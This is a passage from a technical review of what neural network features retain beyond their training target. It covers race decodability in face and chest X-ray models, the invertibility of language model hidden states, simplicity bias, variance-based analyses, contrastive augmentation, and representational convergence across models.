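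Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed them for race using photographs of people of four races. The probes identified race with 61.95% accuracy when the classifier had been trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces, close to the 62.18% for the mixed dataset. A network can therefore have features that distinguish races even if it was trained on faces of only one.

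However, the table compares the probes with guessing, not with an untrained network. Some of the 20-point gap for race could come from information that an untrained network would also have preserved, which might explain why the training faces made so little difference. For Places365 and PIPA, the convolutional layers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the extra information there may not come from training on the stated target.

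Another of their experiments does suggest that training added something. They fine-tuned the original networks to predict the other property from a small dataset, 2% to 10% the size of the original, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same data. Starting from the gender classifier improved accuracy for FaceScrub identities by 7 to 15 percentage points. The gain was 7 to 13 points for Twitter authors, but accuracy for age in the health records changed by only −1.2 to 0.4 points.

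Censoring worked better on UTKFace than on Twitter. For UTKFace, the adversarial version removed almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing and barely lowered gender accuracy, from 90.38% to 90.15%. For Twitter, it lowered target accuracy from 76.22% to 57.97% and still left most of the information about the author. A low probe score after censoring can also mean that the information is still present but harder to extract. Song and Shmatikov raised accuracy for race from 53.28% to 59.38% by reading the censored UTKFace features in a different way. They note that earlier researchers who found lower leakage after adversarial censoring had measured it with logistic regression, a weaker probe than the network the features were trained against.

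### Race in chest X-rays

Medical images provide a test with much larger datasets and more of the necessary controls. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, first showed that the images contain information about race. They trained whole networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and tested them on data from other hospitals. The AUROC for distinguishing each group from the others was between 0.91 and 0.99. Obvious proxies for race did much worse, with body-mass index alone reaching 0.55 and models combining age, sex, disease and body build reaching 0.65 at most. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole.

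This does not hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well across institutions. Their race predictions were less accurate, generalised poorly and seemed to come from other patient characteristics that correlate with race. A probe for race may likewise be picking up some other difference between the groups in its training data.

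Whether a disease detector keeps the information is a separate question. Gichoya and colleagues had also probed disease-trained networks and found that race was decodable. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test with several networks of the same architecture, including one with random weights. They trained a new last layer to predict race from each network's 1,024 features and obtained these AUROCs on CheXpert, a public X-ray dataset:

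| What the network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had no X-rays in its training data, yet its features were as useful for predicting race as those of the disease detectors. The random network came fairly close. The disease detectors' results therefore give no sign that disease training in particular contributed anything, although they would look like strong evidence that disease detectors learn race if compared only with guessing (0.5).

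Glocker and colleagues also explain why a probe that predicts race perfectly would not show that a network uses race. Suppose that two features, h1 and h2, are independent and have equal variance, that the disease score is h1 + h2, and that h1 − h2 reveals race. Both predictions need both features, and a probe can predict race perfectly. But the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, and removing the h1 − h2 direction leaves the disease score unchanged. They consider successful probing necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses information. The claim that it is necessary is safest just before a linear head, because a linear probe can recover whatever information such a head uses. Earlier in a network, a linear probe can miss information that the network uses, as it did in Huang and Chang's counting experiment.

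Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, to see how strongly the features could have encoded race. Its average AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probe on the disease detector, while its disease detection was about as good as before. The ordinary detector's features therefore contained much less accessible information about race than the architecture allowed, and adding more did not improve disease detection. The researchers found no strong evidence that the detector used race. But statistical tests showed differences between Black patients and others in the output for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, so they could not rule out a weak association.

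Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured how strongly networks' features encode 24 patient characteristics and how much linear classifiers use them. They took features from six networks trained on other data and fitted linear classifiers for ten X-ray findings, such as an enlarged heart. To measure the use of each characteristic, they removed the part of the features that a linear regression could predict from it, refitted the classifiers and recorded how far the AUROC for the findings fell.

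| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probes predicted sex best, but removing it made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to predict, yet removing it had at least ten times the effect of removing race. The strength of the association between a characteristic and the finding among the patients best predicted the size of the fall, explaining about half of the variation.

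The removal was only linear, though, and a probe with a hidden layer could still predict sex from the features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five characteristics, the order of importance stayed the same. Their results also describe how new linear classifiers use the features, not how the original networks used them for their own targets. Even if classifiers make little use of race, they may not perform equally well across racial groups. The average gap in AUROC between these groups was 0.069, far larger than the drop from removing race.

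According to *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the final features of disease classifiers for eye and skin images, like those for X-rays, contain substantial information about patients' demographics.

### Do hidden states determine the input?

For language models, there is a proof that the features lose no information about the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) considers transformers that read a text from left to right, as most current chatbots do. Such a model splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of features, called a hidden state, at each token. The paper proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, any two different texts have different hidden states at the last token.

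In the toy encoder (x1, d·x2), two inputs that differ only in colour get the same features only if d is exactly zero, and a random starting value for d has zero probability of being zero.

1. Take two texts and let D be the squared distance between their hidden states, as a function of all the model's weights. Because the model consists of smooth operations of a particular kind (*analytic* ones), D is analytic too.
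2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a plane.
3. At least one choice of weights separates the two texts, for example one that makes the last token attend to the place where they first differ. So D is not zero everywhere.
4. Random starting weights therefore avoid the collisions with probability one. A step of gradient descent can bend and stretch the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so this remains true after any finite number of steps.

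The last step mirrors the toy encoder under weight decay, where d shrinks forever without reaching zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models and found none among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two hidden states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. Their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also used the hidden states at every position in GPT-2 Small to recover 100 texts of 20 tokens without error. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used only the last layer of the same model and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token web passages exactly with their most thorough search. Most failures in their experiments involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

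The theorem does not cover activation functions with a kink, such as the widely used ReLU, or models in which two tokens share exactly the same starting features. It also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) relates the safe amount of rounding to the smallest distance m between any two hidden states in a given set. If each state moves by less than m/2, no two can collide. Rounding each of n features to the nearest multiple of a step s moves a state by at most s√n/2, so there are no collisions if s < m/√n. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features per token, which gives a safe step of about 0.0097 for the final layer and 0.000016 for the first. Coarser rounding might cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after storing the models' *weights* with only 4 or 8 bits each, but that differs from rounding the hidden states.

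The theorem holds even for random weights, so it doesn't show what training for the next word selects. The features can also fully determine a property that no practical probe can recover. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the information is not missing. That is right for properties of the text itself, but the failure still shows that the information is not in a form this probe can use. For a head or a novelty score that works with distances, a difference of 0.001 between two texts is effectively zero.

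### Where the extra information comes from

One explanation, which fits much of the evidence, is that the extra information is left over from the random starting weights. In experiments by Hermann and Lampinen and by Glocker and colleagues, untrained networks passed on a large share of the information that trained ones did. Hermann and Lampinen also compared which pairs of images had similar features in different networks. By this measure, networks trained on one property resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on another property. Kleinman and colleagues' checkerboard networks learned to report colour before switching to their real task, and the longer this earlier training lasted, the more information about colour they kept.

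Race was easier to read from trained X-ray and ImageNet networks than from random ones, by 0.04 to 0.12 in AUROC. Shared low-level features explain this better than leftovers, which cannot account for the gain. Edges and textures help a network recognise both dogs and lungs, and a probe can combine them to predict something else. Song and Shmatikov found that the lower layers of networks trained separately for gender and for race became very similar early in training. Moderately strong censoring of the first two layers of their FaceScrub network lowered gender accuracy by 4 to 6 points, compared with less than 1 point for the last two. This suggests that the lower layers compute things that both predictions need. Stronger censoring of the first layer reduced gender accuracy to chance, probably because training failed.

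The variety of the training data may also affect what a network keeps. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on the faces of either 50 or 500 people, using the same number of images in both cases. The features moved further from their random starting point with 500 people. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a simple target on varied data forces a network to learn more general features than the target seems to require, but they did not test whether these features also contained more about race or identity.

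Incomplete compression could explain why the later layers fail to discard what they receive, which neither earlier explanation does. In Kleinman and colleagues' odd-or-even networks, the extra information rose during training, so it was not a leftover, and only some training settings then removed it. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes in 20 groups. A network trained on its groups ended up with almost no extra information about the classes, but that information did not visibly rise and fall during training.

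The three explanations can all be true at once, and comparing a trained network with its untrained version helps to distinguish them. In Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images, irrelevant properties were harder to decode after training, which suggests that training partly erased information that the untrained network already carried. In the X-rays, race was easier to decode after training, which suggests that features learned for another purpose also carry information about race.

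## Which useful features dominate a representation

Training can also weaken a network's representation of a property that predicts the label perfectly. This tends to happen when another property predicts the label just as well and is easier to compute. Even when a network is trained to output both properties and does so without errors, the easier one usually takes up much more of the feature space.

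### When two properties predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen made versions of their Trifeature images in which two properties always occurred together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could learn the label from shape, colour or both. They then fitted probes on images in which the properties varied independently, to see which properties the network had kept.

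Probes could decode colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less well. In two of the three layers probed, shape was even harder to decode than in the untrained network. When shape and texture occurred together, shape was easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order, with colour easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, which was also the order before training.

A small calculation shows why a head start matters. Suppose that shape and colour both equal the label, which is 1 or −1, and that a fixed encoder outputs (shape, 3·colour). The head computes

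output = u·shape + v·(3·colour)

with u and v starting at zero and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for v is always three times the gradient for u, because colour's feature is three times as large, so v stays equal to 3u. Training stops when u + 3v = 1, which gives u = 0.1 and v = 0.3. Colour then contributes 0.9 of the output and shape 0.1, although either would have been enough alone.

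A network can rely more on an easy property than on a hard one that is more reliable. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary inputs, the easy property was linear, and the hard one was the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is true when they differ. The XOR matched the label in 90% of examples. When the easy property matched the label in 80% of examples, the network still relied on it more than on the XOR. An ideal classifier would have followed the XOR whenever the two disagreed, because the XOR was right more often.

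### Simplicity bias

The tendency of training to find simple solutions is called *simplicity bias*. Researchers had mostly credited it with helping networks generalise, until Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme it could be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a property's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that property.

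In one of their datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions. Networks could learn from the photographs too, since one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

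In artificial data, Shah and colleagues combined a simple property that allowed 95% accuracy with several complex ones that each allowed 100%. Networks reached 100% when trained without the simple property, but when it was included they used only that property and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over training settings. Ensembles and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) did not make the networks use the complex properties either. These experiments measured which properties the networks used and did not test whether a probe could still have read the photographs from the features.

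*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes the bias to particular design choices, especially the activation function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that it also depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a simple rule is right 95% of the time, with no sign of which cases it gets wrong. Correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the simple rule gives the shorter total until there are about 3,500 examples.

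The pattern is similar in photographs from ordinary datasets, though they offer less control. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 directions from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They counted a direction as simple if linear probes could decode it from early layers. Simple directions, such as those that respond to grass or sky, appeared earlier in training, and complex ones tended to matter less to the network's decisions. But the important directions also became decodable from earlier layers as training went on, so some of the link between simplicity and importance may come from the network simplifying the directions it uses most.

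The cue that determines a model's answer can depend on the model's size. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pictures with conflicting cues, such as an object overlaid with the name of a different object. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the pictured object in 29.4% of its answers, while the 27-billion-parameter version chose it in 96.5%. Most of the other cue preferences changed little with size.

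Gavrikov and colleagues also distinguished cues that models ignore from cues that the models' features barely contain. In the four models they examined most closely, prompts could direct almost all answers to either the text or the object, and probes decoded both nearly perfectly. When each colour channel of a picture came from a different object, prompts had little effect, and probes identified the objects with at most 49% accuracy. The researchers did not rank the cues by difficulty, so these results do not test simplicity bias directly.

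### Two properties learned equally well

In all of these experiments, the properties competed to predict one answer. Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by giving each property its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the representation just before the output, and the hard one for around 5%.

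The easy property's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard property. The network used both properties. Shifting the features along the direction for one property could flip the network's output for that property without changing its output for the other. The hard property needed a smaller shift, as we would expect if its two values lie closer together.

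Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first tends to end up with more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still dominated.

The rest has to do with the number of ways to encode a nonlinear property. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two small networks that compute the XOR of two inputs. Network A has one unit for "at least one input is 1" and one for "both inputs are 1", and subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Network B has one unit for each of the two input pairs that make the XOR true, and adds the units' outputs.

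| Inputs | XOR | Features in network A | Features in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | false | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | true | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | true | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | false | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A gives the two "true" cases the same features and keeps the "false" cases apart, while network B does the opposite. No function can convert either set of features into the other, because each lacks a distinction that the other keeps. The XOR accounts for only a third of the variance in either network, even though every feature helps to compute it. For network A, the total squared deviation from the mean is 1.5. A regression on the XOR alone predicts (0, 1) for "true" and (0.5, 0.5) for "false", which leaves a squared deviation of 1, so R² = 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3.

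To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues attributed to the hard property all the variance they could predict from the exact pattern of its four inputs. The gap remained large when the network had learned both properties at the same time, but disappeared when it had learned the hard property first. Learning order and the variety of encodings together therefore explain most of the gap in this small network.

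Factors other than ease also affect how much variance a property receives. Rarer properties received less than common ones of equal difficulty, and in transformers, properties that the network had to output earlier generally received more. Easier properties did not always receive more variance. ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it), gave shape the most variance on single-object images, although they learned colour faster. Convolutional networks without these connections gave colour the most variance on the same images. In small networks trained to convergence with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units), the hard property had slightly more variance than the easy one.

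### What principal component analysis misses

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often plot the first two components to see how a network organises its inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues did this for their network, the plot showed two clear clusters matching the easy property and no sign of the hard one. When they kept only these two components, answers about the easy property were still perfect. Answers about the hard property were no better than guessing until they kept at least four. Adding more easy properties to the task pushed the hard one into later components.

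Large language models can also represent useful information along directions with little variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports how much of a model's variance lies along the direction that best separates true from false statements. In five of nine tasks, that direction held about 1% of the variance or less, while the largest direction at right angles to it held 28% to 43%. In the other four, the truth direction held 3% to 29%.

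Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced the activations in the middle of GPT-2 to their top eight components, which held about 95% of the variance. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity was still 145 when 256 of the 768 components were kept, with about 99.9% of the variance. Some of the increase may come from later layers receiving inputs unlike those they were trained on, rather than from losing the information in the discarded components.

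A single direction can dominate for reasons unrelated to easy properties. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models with up to 70 billion parameters. One direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers because a few activations were enormous. Earlier research had linked these activations to how a model directs attention and found them largely independent of the input.

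This distorts the scores of *sparse autoencoders*, which interpretability researchers use to rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. This barely lowered the score because only about 0.1% of the total variance lay outside that direction. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%.

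### What similarity comparisons report

*Representational similarity analysis* compares two networks without matching their individual features. For each network, researchers compute the distance between the features of every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists of distances. Networks A and B both compute XOR without error, but their distances over the six pairs of inputs have a correlation of −0.79.

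Unequal variance among features can also make comparisons between networks misleading. Suppose a network computes an easy property e and a hard property h, which are independent and each equal to 1 or −1, and its features are (3e, h). The squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in e, 4 if they differ only in h, and 40 if they differ in both. Over many random pairs, these distances have a correlation of 0.99 with those of a network whose only feature is e, and 0.11 with those of a network whose only feature is h. The comparison would suggest that the network computes only the easy property, although it computes both.

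Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard property closely resembled networks trained on only the easy one. In Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, two networks that computed the same hard properties could be less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. The results were qualitatively similar with cosine distance, which ignores the overall length of the feature vectors.

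### Are these really biases?

In their 2025 perspective paper, Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that the differences in variance reflect real differences in computation. An XOR requires different processing from a copied input, and variance affects how hard it is to change the network's answer. They are sympathetic to this view but argue that the analyses still mislead anyone who treats variance as a measure of importance. The two positions are compatible because variance can be a real fact about a network without showing which properties it computes.

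How far a network's computation determines its features depends on what else constrains the network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with almost arbitrary hidden features. To demonstrate this, they chose weights that arranged the features of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. But among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden features of different inputs are. Networks also need task-specific features to withstand noise in their weights, but not to withstand noise in their inputs. These results support the reply for networks under those constraints, although the proof covers only linear networks, which cannot compute an XOR.

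Intervening on features tests their importance better than measuring their variance does, but researchers often use PCA or regression to choose where to intervene, so they may never test a low-variance property. In the small network with two outputs, however, ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight would mostly amplify noise, because at most two directions in the last layer can affect the answers.

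The differences also matter when the features are reused. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the features of networks that had learned both the easy and the hard property, using labels that the two properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

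## Whether broader training targets give more general features

Lampinen and colleagues' new classifiers could use either an easy or a hard property only because the original network had learned to output both. If its target had required only the easy property, its features might not have captured the hard one. Training on a broader target leads a network to retain more information, but how much more depends on what the loss penalises.

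| Training target | What the loss rewards | What the network may drop |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | Differences between classes | Differences within a class |
| Several tasks at once | Anything that at least one task needs | Anything that no task needs |
| Contrastive learning | Whatever identifies an image after random alterations | Whatever the alterations change |
| Image-caption matching | What an image and its caption have in common | Visual details that captions omit |
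| Reconstruction | Whatever helps to fill in missing pixels | Details that affect few pixels |
| Next-token prediction | Whatever changes the probabilities of later text | Differences between texts that can continue in the same ways |

The simplest way to broaden a target is to add classes. Kleinman and colleagues' odd-or-even networks could discard the difference between cats and dogs without making worse predictions. A network trained on all ten labels could not, though it could still discard a dog's pose. Training a network to reconstruct the image would penalise discarding the pose, but if the loss is the squared error over all pixels, a large area of sky counts for more than a small bird.

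*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations are suitable. It counts contrastive learning, reconstruction and next-token prediction as multi-task training, because each poses many small prediction problems. The argument does not cover a task that needs something none of the others need. The paper also points out that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, does very well on purely visual tasks, although its loss rewards only the information that images and captions share. Captions may mention most of what those tasks need, or the network may keep other details that its loss does not reward, as the X-ray networks did with race.

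### How colour augmentation removes colour

Contrastive learning needs no labels. The researcher makes two randomly altered versions of each image, using *augmentations* such as cropping or changing the colours, and the network learns to recognise that they belong together. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss as

L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

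Here q and k⁺ are the network's outputs for the two versions, each k⁻ is its output for a different image, and τ is a constant. All outputs have length 1. The loss is low when q points in the same direction as k⁺ and away from every k⁻.

Suppose that there are four images: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. We compare each image with one of the other three, picked at random, and set τ to 1. The network can encode shape as 1 or −1, colour as 1 or −1, or both. The average loss depends on whether the augmentation repaints every version red or blue at random:

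| What the output encodes | Loss without repainting | Loss with repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same output for all images) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Colour only | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| Shape only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Shape and colour | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Without repainting, encoding both properties works best, because colour distinguishes the red circle from the blue one. With repainting, two versions of the same image have different colours half the time, so encoding only colour is worse than encoding nothing. An ordinary classifier's loss did not change when the network copied colour into a feature that its head ignored, but this loss rises if colour reaches the output. The penalty applies only to the output of a small final network, the projection head, which researchers usually discard before reusing the features. Earlier layers can therefore keep some information about colour.

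Real networks lose colour information this way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) used SimSiam, a related method that trains a network to give the two versions similar features without comparing them with other images, in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*. The more strongly they altered the colours during training, the less information the features held about an image's colours, and the worse a linear classifier did at recognising flowers and food. When they also trained the network to predict how the two versions differed in cropping and colour, flower accuracy rose from 59.19% to 72.18%. In separate experiments, *Planckian Jitter* (2022) reports that removing the colour augmentation improved flower accuracy by 12.75 percentage points.

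Xiao and colleagues found the same effect for rotation. They trained a linear probe to identify which of four rotations had been applied to an image (chance is 25%). Adding rotation to the augmentations reduced the probe's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, and object recognition accuracy fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%. The probe reached 72.3% on features from a network trained on class labels, so a target without labels does not always preserve more information.

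In theory, augmentations determine which features self-supervised training learns, as labels do for a classifier. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors behind an image into "content", which the augmentations leave unchanged, and "style", which they may change. It proves that, under certain conditions, training recovers the content up to an invertible transformation. But *Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether learning to ignore the augmented properties fully explains why augmentations help, since colour changes are standard even though many later tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour.

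Researchers also disagree on whether contrastive networks use colour more than supervised ones. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that images reconstructed from a contrastive network became less colourful with layer depth, and cites earlier evidence that such networks retain less colour than supervised ones. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports instead that contrastive features rely more on colour and contain less information about shape. Neither result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding, because theirs compares weaker with stronger colour changes within one method.

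Even with these losses, training without labels can produce more reusable features. Lee and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, then fitted linear classifiers to their features for 11 other datasets. SimSiam, which uses no labels, produced better features than supervised training for all 11 datasets. MoCo v2, a contrastive method that also uses no labels, did so for seven. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised network was trained for 100 epochs and the others for 500.

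### Why predicting the next token can require a hidden state

The best prediction of the next word may depend on something about the source of the text that no single word reveals, which would make next-word prediction a broader target than it sounds. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, then emit 0 or 1 at random. A reader who starts in the middle has to work out which step comes next.

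The reader's *belief state* is the probability of each possible next step. To update it after a token, we multiply each step's probability by the chance that the step would produce that token, rescale the results to add up to 1, and shift each probability to the following step. For example, suppose the reader starts with all steps equally likely and sees a 1. The fixed-1 step always produces a 1 and the random step does so half the time, so the token is twice as likely to have come from the fixed-1 step. The next step is then the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

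| Tokens seen | Next step is: fixed 0 | fixed 1 | random | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the best prediction is an even chance of 0 or 1. But if the next token is 0, the one after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The current prediction doesn't distinguish these cases, so a recurrent network, which carries forward only its own summary of the past, has to keep the two belief states apart. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens and could work out the belief state again each time, so experiments are needed to find out whether its features contain it.

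Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial processes with known hidden states. For one process with three states, the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 features in the final layer to the correct beliefs recovered this pattern. The fit improved during training and remained good on inputs left out of the regression. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the regression had not just forced the features into the desired shape.

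Another process emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The final layer did not represent all of the belief states, but the features of all layers combined did, as we would expect if the network discards distinctions that no longer affect its next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Because the regression had already mapped the features onto beliefs, this shows that the beliefs can be decoded from the features, but not that they account for most of the features' variance.

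A belief state contains all the information that past tokens give about future tokens, which is more than is needed to predict the next token alone. It doesn't have to contain anything else. If two different worlds produced the same text with the same probabilities, next-token prediction would not train a model to tell them apart.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Networks trained on different targets might still learn similar features, because their data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues propose that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

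Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the 10 nearest pictures in the vision model's feature space and the 10 nearest captions in the language model's, then calculated what share of the 10 matched. Unrelated features would score about 0.01, and identical ones would score 1. Better language models generally scored higher, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

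Two other results link the agreement between models' features to the breadth of training. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar features. CLIP's features were closer to those of the language models than other vision models' features were, but fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs reduced the agreement.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: more tasks leave fewer possible solutions, larger models are better at finding the best solution, and simplicity bias steers models towards the same simple one. They also prove a form of convergence for certain contrastive learners in an idealised world, where every kind of observation records each event without losing anything. In the features of these learners, the similarity of two observations is, up to a constant,

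log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Because these probabilities are the same for pictures and words in such a world, the similarities are too. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues expect the missing information to limit how far the features can agree. In their experiments, longer captions did increase agreement.

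Simplicity bias could also make networks converge without making their features more general, because the networks can all leave out the same information. All four of Shah and colleagues' image networks, for example, used the handwritten digit and not the photograph below it.

### How well the convergence holds up

Part of the similarity between models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure based on the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Untrained models scored 0.864 with each other and trained models scored 0.612, which suggests that architecture accounts for some of the resemblance and that training made the models less alike.

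Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA scores also depend on model size. Having more features raises the score even for unrelated data, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both effects, they repeated the entire comparison many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry.

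*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. But when each shared link was given less weight the more its length differed between the two models, the scores fell sharply and the advantage of larger models shrank. The models were much more similar in which inputs they grouped together, both locally and globally, than in how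 far apart they placed them.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also a coarse test, because the nearest available picture may not be very similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million pairs instead. The share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it fell much less for two vision models or two language models. With more pairs to choose from, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the neighbourhood to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

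Their ImageNet measurements support a gap between vision and language models more clearly than they support this division into coarse and fine. Using long captions, they correlated the distances between inputs in one model with those in another. For distances between class averages, the correlation between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the lowest correlation between two vision models. Within classes, vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, so they fell short by a similar proportion at both levels.

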